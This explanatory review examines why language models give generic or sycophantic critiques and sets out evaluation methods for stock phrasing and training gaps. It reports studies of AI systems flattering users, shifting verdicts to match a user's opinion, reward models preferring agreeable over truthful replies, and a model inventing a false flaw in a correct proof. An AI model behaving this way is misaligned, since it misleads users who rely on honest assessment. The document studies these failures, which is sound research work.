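These details suggest how a gap in the training questions could lead to generic answers. For example, a user might give WebGPT the argument about books and ask whether it is sound.

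The model was trained on thousands of example explanations and almost no critiques, so most of its drafts will probably explain the topic. A typical draft might describe how reading affects the brain, with three citations. A rarer one might give wealth as a possible explanation for both facts.

The reward model then scores the drafts. In nearly all the comparisons it was trained on, raters were choosing between explanations, so it gives high scores to the features raters preferred in explanations, such as citations, a confident tone and a clear structure. The draft about the brain has all of these. Very few comparisons could have trained the reward model to score an answer lower for missing the flaw in an argument.

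Correcting this mistake would also barely reduce the training loss. If the reward model ranked every fact-checking pair the wrong way round by 1 point, the average loss would be less than 0.01 higher than if it ranked them correctly by the same margin, because those pairs make up only 0.9% of the data. This small penalty doesn't make the mistake inevitable, since a large network can learn a rare pattern without losing a common one. But 137 examples are not many to learn from, especially when WebGPT's raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

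Finally, the system favours drafts with high scores. Best-of-64 returns the draft about wealth only if the model writes one and the reward model ranks it first. Reinforcement learning could make the model worse at critiques, because none of the training questions asked for one. Any change in its critiques would be a side effect of training on other questions, much as "goblin" spread to answers where OpenAI had not rewarded it. The user would then get a well-organised explanation of reading and health instead of an assessment of the argument, probably in the same layout as the model's other answers.

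This account is an inference that the WebGPT experiments did not test, though some findings are consistent with it. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and Singhal and colleagues found that, on WebGPT's questions, a reward based only on length worked almost as well as a learned one. But accepting assumptions could have other causes, including the tendencies of the base model.

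The closest support comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from a much broader mix of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and reported the result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including that "some experts believe" eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. The researchers suspected two causes for such errors. The model may not have learned to challenge false premises because few training prompts contained them. The researchers had also told raters to reward humility, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedging even when a question had a clear answer.

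Tuning did not create the error in the sock answer, since GPT-3 also accepted the premise and replied that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. Tuning did not remove the error either, and it made the answer sound more authoritative. The answer seems to fit the researchers' explanation, because it applies a familiar style to a question that needed correcting. But they chose the question to illustrate the problem, and they did not test their explanation by adding more questions with false premises to the training data.

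### Skills the model already has

The main objection is that a model doesn't need ratings to learn critique. Its base model was already trained on many reviews, debates and corrections, so tuning may only need to teach it to do what the user asks.

InstructGPT provides some evidence for this too. More than 96% of its training data was in English, and only a tiny part was computer code, yet it could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something general about following instructions.

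However, these examples mostly involve familiar tasks in an unfamiliar language or subject. Writing a story in French is similar to the many writing requests in the training data, but writing a critique is a different kind of task. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages, so its most common habit from training sometimes overrode the instruction.

Another of their experiments suggests that the mix of tasks matters a great deal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and did the same with another collection, T0. They compared both models with a third, fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts, most of them similar to what OpenAI's customers were asking. None of the three had been through reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the third model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0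 model only 26.8% of the time. This is probably because FLAN and T0 contain a lot of classification and short question answering, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. But people wrote the answers in the smaller set specifically for this project, so the quality and style of the examples could also explain some of the difference.

Both views could be partly right. A base model may be able to critique an argument but still default to explaining it, in which case a few hundred examples might be enough to correct the habit. Training copies of one model on the same data, with different numbers of critique requests added, would test this directly. The objection is stronger for current models, which have far more general skill than GPT-3 did.

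### Later training sets

Later datasets are much broader, but it's hard to tell how many critique requests they contain because their published categories usually don't include critique. Contractors sorted the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model into ten types. The largest were generating text (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%), and rewriting made up 6.6%. Critique requests could have been counted under "rewrite", "classification" or "other". According to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), later datasets adapted this scheme and added types such as role play, maths and translation. The survey's list of instruction types doesn't include critique either.

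Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used a language model to label two large public sets of example answers. In the Tulu 3 set, which has about 940,000 examples, 36% were maths, 25% sought information and 15% were coding. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10%, compared with about 30% of the other set, SmolTalk, which was designed for small conversational models.

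Public preference data still leans towards explanation. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that information seeking was the largest category in all four general-purpose sets they labelled, from 37% of ORPO to 51% of HelpSteer. Most of these prompts asked for detailed explanations, summaries or factual clarification. Editing, which might include some critiques, made up 2–6% of each set.

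A small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of examples. If 0.1% of the Tulu 3 set were critique requests, it would contain about 940 of them, 14 times the number of fact-checking demonstrations in WebGPT. The low percentages are therefore weak evidence that models trained on these sets had little training in critique.

Datasets from 2026 have similar problems with labelling. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a mix based on Tulu 3 as 45% general, 25% maths, and 10% each for code, instruction following and safety. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, 80.1% of the fine-tuning data falls under "general instruction following", and the preference data is labelled only for harmfulness and how it handles reasoning. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct in more detail. The data includes 27,284 pairs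 of general chat and 31,449 on following precise instructions, but finding any critiques would require searching the chat pairs.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning only to follow precise instructions, such as length limits. As it improved at this, its scores on a test of general chat fell. Training on a broader mix of tasks kept the chat scores high and produced similar gains in instruction following. This is good evidence that leaving something out of reinforcement learning can make a model worse at it. But the broader mix also added a reward from an AI judge for well-written chat answers, so the higher chat scores may have come from the new reward as well as the new questions.

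Developers can now fill such gaps with less human labor than OpenAI could in 2021, when each WebGPT comparison took a person about ten minutes. For one version of Olmo 3, the developers took preferred answers from a large model and rejected answers from a much smaller one, so no rater had to compare them. Developers could do the same with thousands of critique requests, provided that the larger model wrote better critiques.

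### How often people ask for critiques

A gap in the training questions matters more if users often ask for the kind of help that is missing. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages, sent between May 2024 and June 2025, into 24 types. "Edit or critique provided text" accounted for 10.6% of the messages.

Most of these were probably requests for editing. The classifier's instructions define the category as "improving or modifying text provided by the user", and all five examples are edits, such as proofreading an article or shortening a paragraph. Someone who asks whether an argument is sound might not want any change to the text, and the classifier could have put that message under tutoring or specific information. The 10.6% therefore doesn't measure how common critique requests were, and their true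 share could be higher.

The labels are also imprecise. When the researchers grouped the 24 types into seven broad topics, agreement between the classifier and the majority of human labellers was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers' agreement with each other was only 0.47. The study also excluded business accounts, where people may be more likely to ask for comments on a report or proposal.

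*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found a similar share, 8.07%, in a public collection of chatbot conversations. That figure is based on the same label, so it doesn't separate critique from editing either.

ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Nobody has published what fraction of the "edit or critique" messages asked for an assessment of an argument, but if it was one in ten, that would be about 28 million a day.

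It is even harder to know what the leading commercial models learned from, because most of their developers do not disclose their preference data, as Djuhera and colleagues note. These companies may have much better coverage than the public datasets, because they can see what users ask for and some train on users' conversations. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, which implies that OpenAI can train on other users' messages. But including critique requests is not enough if raters reward polished answers that miss the flaw, and the companies' rating records are also private.

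## How models respond when asked to critique an argument

A good critic restates an argument fairly, finds the premise or step that fails and explains why. If nothing fails, the critic accepts the argument as sound. A model that objected to every argument would catch all the bad ones but still be useless as a critic.

Arguments can be hard to restate because people often leave out premises they take for granted. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to identify the type of reasoning, then rewrite the argument as premises and a conclusion, adding unstated premises where necessary. The model then turns each premise into a formal statement. This lets code check whether the conclusion follows and which premises it depends on, but a critic still has to ask whether the premises are true.

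### A specific critique and a generic one

Suppose a user asks a model to critique this argument. "Our town put speed cameras at the ten junctions that had the most accidents last year. Accidents there have since fallen from 100 a year to 70. Cameras therefore prevent accidents, and every junction should have one."

A generic reply, also invented, might read: "You raise an important point about road safety, and your use of figures is a real strength. However, the argument oversimplifies a complex issue. Many factors affect accident rates, and more evidence is needed before drawing firm conclusions."

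A better reply, again invented, might read: "You credit the cameras with the fall because it came after them. But the town picked these junctions after an unusually bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck. If they normally have about 70 accidents a year between them, you should expect about 70 the next year even without cameras. To tell whether the cameras helped, you'd need to compare these junctions with equally bad ones that got no cameras. You also have no figures for quiet junctions, so you can't conclude that cameras would help there."

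Nothing in the generic reply is false, and a rater might well like it. One way to show that it is generic is to fix the flaw in the argument and check whether the reply still fits. If the town had chosen junctions by lottery and compared them with the others for several years, the objection about bad luck would no longer apply, but the generic reply would need no changes. It would also fit an argument about school uniforms if "road safety" and "accident rates" were replaced with the new topic. A model that replies this way will repeat itself across arguments, so generic critique is often stock phrasing as well.

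### Tests of early models

A critic has to notice when a question or argument rests on a false premise. OpenAI's researchers ran a small test of this on WebGPT, writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For the moon landing, the questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened and why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions.

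The models tended to answer inaccurately more often when the question affirmed the false belief. However, they refuted the beliefs more often than they supported them, and the wording had no clear effect on that. The researchers considered the results suggestive but inconclusive. Each model answered only 20 questions of each type, so its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The three wordings also asked for different facts, and giving the date of the moon landing is easier than explaining a hoax that never happened.

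In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested assistants for sycophancy, which is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken view. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment briefly on arguments, poems and maths solutions. They then repeated each request, adding a sentence to say that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it.

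GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. Feedback usually became more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. In one example, Claude 2 told a user who liked an argument that it was strong, and told a user who didn't like the same argument that it was not very convincing. The argument's quality can't explain this difference.

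This is good evidence that the assistants' opinions depended on the user's. It is weaker evidence about how well they critiqued arguments, because the researchers measured how positive each reply was, which doesn't show whether the reply found the flaw.

### Training models to write critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage. For example, one summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should mention that the setting was a video game. The models also learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws and judge whether a critique was helpful.

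Raters found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of a comparison model trained in the style of InstructGPT, but less often than critiques written by people. Both models started from the same base model, so the improvement came from later training. This is the most direct evidence that adding critique data helps. However, the best model was also trained to write these summaries, so some of its advantage may have come from familiarity with the task. The comparison model had no training on the task, and the researchers were surprised by how helpful its critiques were. This supports the view that models have some skill at critique before they are trained for it.

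Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could explain the flaws it could detect. They compared two ways of choosing between two summaries the model had written. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with people judging whether the flaws were real and how serious they were. If the model could describe every flaw it detected, the critiques should have been about as useful as the estimates.

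On summaries, choosing by the model's estimates worked better than choosing by its critiques, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. But a model can also recognise a weak summary from clues such as its style, without knowing what is wrong with it. On simple addition and a reading test, choosing by critique worked better.

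Summaries are easier to critique than arguments in one respect, because a critic can check a summary against the original passage. The speed-camera argument has no such source. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much similar training would improve critiques of arguments.

### Feedback on student work

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) studied feedback on longer work. They gave seven models 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers, along with the instructor's marking criteria. GPT-4o then labelled the types of comment in each reply. The table shows the range across the models.

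| Type of comment | Replies containing it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Praise | 35 for every model |
| Specific advice on the assignment | 30–35 |
| Criticism of the approach | 26–35 |
| Criticism of the content | 5–30 |
| Correction of errors | 0–5 |

The models included praise in every reply and rarely corrected errors. This may not be flattery, because the error category mainly covers slips such as mistakes in wording or grammar. The models criticised the approach in most replies, and several often criticised the content too. The instructions asked them to make constructive suggestions and to remember that the students had only two hours, which probably encouraged gentle feedback.

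The counts don't show whether a criticism was specific or correct. Alibaba's Qwen2 wrote that one group's learning objectives "could be further aligned with the specific competences students should acquire", which would fit almost any lesson plan. Google's Gemini wrote that another group's objective of knowing "the socio-historical context" was too general, which at least refers to something in the text. Both appear as examples of content criticism. GPT-4o labelled the feedback from all seven models, including its own. The models were the versions available in September 2024, so the results are limited evidence about current ones.

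### Naming known fallacies

More recently, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in *The Memory Trap*. They reused 296 arguments from Sharma and colleagues' test set, each labelled with a known fallacy, and wrote 40 sound arguments on topics from the same set. In each request, the user asked for a brief comment and mentioned having written the argument.

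With no memory of earlier conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the fallacy in 21.0% of the flawed arguments, and Claude Fable 5 missed it in 18.7%. None of the five Claude models claimed to find a flaw in more than 4% of the sound arguments.

The scoring would miss many generic critiques. A judge model, Sonnet 4.6, sorted replies to sound arguments by whether they asserted a flaw, only raised doubts, or accepted the argument. Only replies that asserted a flaw counted as mistakes, so a reply saying that a sound argument needed more evidence could pass.

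In one published example, Claude Opus 4.7 critiqued a business argument for serving existing and new customers at the same time. It praised the argument for rejecting a false choice, but also complained of "vague evidence" and called it "more suggestive than conclusive". Both criticisms would fit almost any argument that cites no figures, yet the reply still counted as free of false criticism.

### How a short note changes the critique

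Liang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how memory affects later answers. In one experiment, a user described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through, and the model wrote itself a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and asked the model to comment on a sound argument. These are the shares of sound arguments in which each model then claimed to find a flaw:

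| Model | Sound arguments wrongly faulted |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% |

When given such a note, Opus 4.7 called the same business argument a straw man, because nobody had proposed choosing between the two groups of customers. GPT-5.6 became only slightly more critical.

False alarms on this scale make a critique hard to use. Suppose half of a user's arguments are sound. Even if Fable 5 caught every fallacy after reading such a note, about 35% of the arguments it faulted would be sound. Without the note, the figure would be at most about 5%. The researchers tested these notes only on sound arguments, so it isn't clear whether the notes helped the models catch more fallacies.

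Notes from conversations in which a user asked for kindness had the opposite effect, raising the share of fallacies missed from 21.0% to 26.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18.7% to 24.2% for Fable 5. The models' weights did not change, so a few sentences of context were enough to make a model more lenient or more severe.

A false critique can also be specific. Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a proof from a mathematical olympiad that human graders had awarded full marks. Without a note, the model accepted the proof all ten times. With notes from a user who wanted blunt criticism, it marked the proof down six times out of ten. In one reply it objected that the proof never established a certain lower bound, which it called essential to the final contradiction. The contradiction actually depended on an upper bound, which the proof did establish. The reply looks like a good critique because it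 names a step and explains why it supposedly fails, and a rater would have to follow the proof to see the mistake.

Other recent tests ask models to classify reasoning instead of commenting on it. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that models had trouble detecting fallacies and identifying types of argument, though some failures had little to do with judgement. Qwen3-32B ran out of space before answering in 78% of 2,953 reasoning tasks. According to *RPCBench* (2026), existing benchmarks also test whether models can find the earliest mistake in a mathematical solution or notice a flawed premise without being told to look for one. These skills are all useful for critique, but a model could do well on the tests and still give users generic feedback.

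### Explanations for poor critiques

A model may critique an argument badly because its training contained too few examples of critique. Its raters may also have rewarded agreement, or been unable to tell a good critique from a bad one. Or the model may be unable to find the flaw. A model could have more than one of these problems, but each would lead to different results.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
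|---|---|
| Too few examples | Adding critiques to the training data improves critiques of new arguments, with the same base model and raters |
| Raters prefer agreement | Raters reward replies that share the user's view, and the trained model omits flaws when it knows that view |
| Raters cannot judge critiques | Raters with no stake in the argument choose bad critiques, especially of difficult arguments, and expert ratings fix the problem |
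| Limits of reasoning | The model cannot find the flaw even when someone asks it directly whether and where the argument fails |

**Too few examples.** Critique-like requests made up only about 1% of WebGPT's training data, but that doesn't show that the shortage caused bad critiques. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues is the closest to the test in the table, but it used summaries. Nobody seems to have published a version that uses arguments, including sound ones.

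Critique data would need to include sound arguments, because without them a model could learn to find fault with everything. Saunders and colleagues' models had to critique every summary, even a perfect one. A separate score estimated whether the summary needed a critique, whereas a chatbot has to decide that within its reply.

The memory results also complicate this explanation, because a short note greatly changed how the Claude models critiqued, with no new training. If a model can already critique in several ways, extra examples may mostly affect which one it uses by default.

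Raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

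A small preference can have a large effect after training, as earlier calculations showed for a stock phrase. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's feedback on arguments became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning. But the feedback was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the ratings used in it can't be the only cause.

Later work on open models attributes more of the sycophancy to earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small model families on three measures of sycophancy after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In one of the tests, even the base models often accepted a user's premise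 without challenging it.

This is strong evidence against blaming the preference stage alone, at least for small models. Ratings could still have contributed indirectly, because models that had already been preference-tuned wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The ratings their developers used could have influenced those examples, much as a reward that favored mentions of goblins put goblins into OpenAI's later training data.

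Average scores can also hide changes in when a model gives in to a user. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 models from different points in training. They showed each version a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly given, then had the user disagree. In one story, someone puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Hermes 3 abandoned its verdict on that story 12% of the time after a neutral remark and 94% of the time after the user stated the opposite opinion.

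Most of the models already tended to give way under pressure before any tuning as assistants, but Huang and Cai found that which stories a model gave way on depended mainly on later training. For Tülu 3 8B, they measured how much other versions of the model could reduce the error left after predicting this pattern from answers given without pressure. The version saved after preference tuning reduced that error by 85%, compared with only 19% for a model tuned differently from the same base.

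If the same is true of critiques, preference tuning could change which arguments a model treats leniently without changing its average score much. But these results concern moral verdicts and factual claims, and preference tuning doesn't always involve human raters, as Olmo 3 showed.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how many flaws a model leaves out to please the user. Sharma and colleagues varied the user's stated opinion but scored only how positive the feedback was. Liang and colleagues scored whether the reply identified the flaw, but the user always claimed to have written the argument. Combining the two designs would be fairly easy, since both use the same arguments.

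Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose between two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

This result fits the explanation that raters can't always tell which reply is right. A wish to be agreed with doesn't easily explain it, because users, not the workers, had stated the misconceptions. Some workers may have believed the misconceptions too, but that would also make them poor judges of the replies.

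Saunders and colleagues found a similar weakness in people looking for flaws. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect error. Other people found the intended error only 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques. People agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, about the same rate as for comparing summaries.

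Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much a better judge of replies could help. They drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to agree with users, then kept the reply that a reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 chose a reply that agreed with the user about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply would have chosen one that agreed only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had written at least one truthful reply, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that agreed with the user.

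This shows that bad scoring can suppress good answers a model is able to write. It doesn't show how much of the bad scoring came from raters' mistakes, because the reward model could also have made errors. Researchers could find out by having experts and ordinary raters compare the same critiques, then training a model on each set of ratings and testing both models on new arguments. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

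**Limits of reasoning.** Models in *ArgBench* had trouble identifying fallacies when asked to, which gives this explanation some support. But the newer Claude models usually found the fallacies in Liang and colleagues' test, and they may find even more when asked directly.

While checking their test, Liang and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to classify arguments as sound or fallacious and took the majority of five answers. It marked 37 of the first 40 flawed arguments (92.5%) as fallacious. When asked only for a brief comment, it identified the fallacy in 79.0% of the full set. The comparison is rough, since 40 arguments is a small sample and it is easier to say that an argument is fallacious than to identify the fallacy. Still, Saunders and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on summaries, where models seemed to detect more flaws than they explained.

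Limited reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain every failure to spot a familiar fallacy in a short argument. It could matter much more for a long argument in a specialised field, where finding the bad step may require knowledge the model lacks. Better examples and ratings might teach the model to admit that it can't tell whether such an argument works, but wouldn't necessarily enable it to find the flaw.

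## How evaluators can detect stock phrasing and coverage gaps

An evaluator who suspects a model of stock phrasing should start with its answers, which anyone can collect, and look for a cause only after confirming that the repetition is real. Coverage gaps need further tests, because a model can be bad at one type of request without repeating itself. This table lists the main tests in a sensible order:

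| Test | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | Model and human answers to the same questions | Anyone |
| Comparison with the base model | The base model itself | Anyone if the developer has released it |
| Broader measures of repetition | Answers to many different questions | Anyone |
| Reward audit | Scores from the reward model | The developer, or anyone if the reward model is public |
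| Results by question type | Enough test questions of each type | Anyone, though few outsiders can check the training data |
| Critique tests | Arguments with known flaws, and sound ones | Anyone with careful raters |

### Counting phrases

Suppose a phrase appears in 20 of 1,000 model answers (2%) and 5 of 1,000 human answers (0.5%). If the model and the people were equally likely to use it, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 25 in 2,000, or 1.25%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates would then be

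√(0.0125 × 0.9875 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. The observed difference is 1.5 points, so z is about 3. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, about once in 400 tests.

This is good evidence if the evaluator chose the phrase in advance, but much weaker evidence if the phrase came from a search through everything the model wrote. In a test of 10,000 phrases that people and the model use equally often, about 25 would reach the same z by chance, and about half of those would look like overuse. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because z can't reach 3 for a phrase that appears in fewer than nine of the 2,000 answers.

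One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% across 10,000 phrases, z has to reach about 4.6. A phrase used five times in the human answers would then have to appear 33 times in the model's answers to be flagged. A less demanding remedy is to find suspicious phrases with one set of questions and test them on a new set. Most likely, none of the 25 false alarms would pass a second time.

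Answer length could explain the entire difference. In Davey and colleagues' comparison, model answers were about four times as long as human ones. If both used a phrase equally often per word, about four times as many model answers would contain it, which matches the 20 and 5 in this example. Cutting answers to the same length fixes most of this problem but also removes many closing lines.

Giving people and the model the same questions helps the evaluator identify wording that a subject requires. An answer about diabetes has to mention glucose or blood sugar, whoever writes it. The evaluator can also compare the answers question by question, ignoring questions where both or neither used the phrase. Suppose four of the five human uses were in answers to questions where the model also used the phrase. Then only the model used it on 16 questions and only a person used it on one, so z rises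 to 15/√17, or about 3.6.

Evaluators should count each question only once when measuring how often a model uses a phrase. Fifty answers to a question about weaving might all contain "tapestry" because of the subject, and counting them separately would make the word look like a stock phrase.

Good human answers are becoming harder to find, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tried to collect some online. Answers written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 are less likely to be machine-written, but they can't cover recent subjects.

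Comparing the tuned model with its base model shows what tuning changed. Base models often don't reply to a question the way an assistant would, so Juzek and Ward had theirs continue half-finished texts. An evaluator could do the same with half-finished human answers, though this would miss any habits in how the assistant opens an answer.

Published lists of "AI words" go out of date. A list built around "delve" would not have caught GPT-5.1's repeated mentions of goblins. Paech and colleagues recommend building a separate list for each model, because the overused phrases differ between model families. The same reasoning applies to each new release of a model.

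### Repetition beyond exact phrases

Other measures score repetition in a whole collection of text without a list of stock phrases. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, so a lower score means more repetition. For example, the openings "here is a guide" and "here is a list" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67.

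Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Paech and colleagues therefore combine it with measures that correct for length, including the share of different words within a moving 500-token window. The moving window suits a long story, but it can miss a phrase that appears once in every answer, because two uses will rarely fall within the same window. To detect stock phrasing, an evaluator should take the same number of words from each of many answers and calculate distinct-n for the whole pool.

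A *compression ratio* uses ordinary file-compression software such as gzip, which saves space by storing repeated strings only once:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher gzip compression ratio means more repetition. However, gzip can match a string only with text in the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 14 English answers as long as those from Davey and colleagues' models. If a model uses a closing line in one answer out of 50, most of the repeats will be too far apart to affect the ratio.

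Neither measure detects a sentence pattern that recurs with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) detects such patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" become the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

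Their software counts sequences of four to eight parts of speech across a collection of texts and treats the most frequent ones as *templates*. The researchers then calculate the share of texts with at least one template, the number of templates per word, and the compression ratio of the part-of-speech sequences.

Researchers tested whether more random word choice would reduce the repetition in film reviews written by an early OLMo model, and it made almost no difference. At every randomness setting, 96% to 98% of the reviews contained a six-word template. A small change could be hard to see in rates so close to 100%, but the number of templates per word also barely changed. Randomness seems to vary the words more than the sentence patterns.

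Sampling settings can badly distort a measurement. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the compression ratio for open-ended text rose from about 6 to 703, probably because the texts all began from the same blank prompt, which would have made the model write the same thing every time. Evaluators should therefore use the settings that ordinary users get.

Evaluators also need to compare the templates in a model's output with those in human writing, because some are common in both. The template "adjective, noun, conjunction, adjective, noun" appeared in 83 of the OLMo model's 500 reviews, but it is an ordinary pattern in English. Shaib and colleagues compared models' summaries with human-written ones and found that the models used templates more often.

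About three-quarters of the templates in the models' text were also common in a sample of a base model's training text, compared with 35% of those in human text. The researchers conclude that models learn these patterns before tuning. But tuning could still make a model use them more often, just as the formula for the optimum increases the probability of phrases that the starting model already used. Testing this would require comparing how often the base and tuned models use each template.

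Part-of-speech templates miss "not X, but Y" when X and Y vary in length, so evaluators need a flexible search pattern for that construction, like the ones Boggia used. The templates also miss the layout of a whole answer. To detect that, someone has to label what each part of the answer does, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did.

*Embedding similarity* compares the content of two answers. If *a* and *b* are the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for them, their cosine similarity is

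(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as geometric vectors. As the dispute over null comparisons showed, the result means little without a suitable baseline. The measure is better for checking whether a model repeats its ideas than whether it repeats its wording.

### Auditing the reward

If a phrase passes these tests, an evaluator with access to the reward model can check whether it raises the reward by adding it to a set of answers and recording how much each score changes. Any edit could make an answer less natural, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a neutral phrase of similar length. The evidence is stronger if removing the phrase from answers that already contain it lowers the score.

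The evaluator can put the average change into the formula for the optimum to predict roughly how far the phrase could spread at a given β. Detecting a small effect takes a fairly large sample. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across answers, the evaluator needs about 240 answers for an average effect of 0.096 points to reach a z of 3.

Evaluators can also compare existing answers to the same task, as OpenAI did in its audit of creature words. These answers are more natural than edited ones, but they may differ in more than the stock phrase.

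A regression can check many features at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied this method to a public reward model whose training had included 160,800 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and fitted the equation

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₉x₁₉

Here *a* depends on the prompt, and each *x* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each *b* estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. Under the logistic formula, a 0.81-point lead means a rater has a 69% chance of choosing the more eloquent answer, compared with 52.4% in the earlier example.

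An earlier version of the reward model, trained on WebGPT's comparisons and two other datasets but not on Anthropic's, gave eloquence 1.40 points. Adding comparisons can therefore reduce how many points a reward model gives a style, as well as increase it.

The regression shows only an association. Eloquent answers may also have been clearer or better informed, and the regression can't separate those qualities from eloquence unless they are among its 19 features. Revel and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with human raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only positive tone had a clear effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model's choice would stop matching the raters' rose by about 13%.

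The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction to their regression because testing 19 features, like testing 10,000 phrases, can produce false positives by chance, though fewer. They also found that some labels changed when a different AI model assigned them. An audit like this tests only the features someone chose, so it could easily miss a preference as odd as the one for goblins.

Outsiders can run both kinds of audit on public reward models, but the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot trained on a private reward model. For such a chatbot, they can instead show people the same answer with and without a stock phrase and ask which they prefer. This tests whether human preferences could explain the chatbot's use of the phrase, but not whether the developer's reward model favoured it.

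### Breaking results down by question type

An average can hide complete failure on a rare type of question. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test questions ask for a critique, and a model answers 90% of the other questions well but gets every critique wrong. Its overall score is 89.1%, only 0.9 percentage points lower than if it had done equally well on critiques.

Averages can hide stock phrasing in the same way. If half of the model's critiques open with the same phrase, that adds only 5 answers per 1,000 to the phrase's overall rate, equal to the human rate in the phrase-counting example.

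Ten critiques are too few for reporting them separately to help much. If the model got five right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The evaluator needs more questions of the rare type. With 200 critique requests, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

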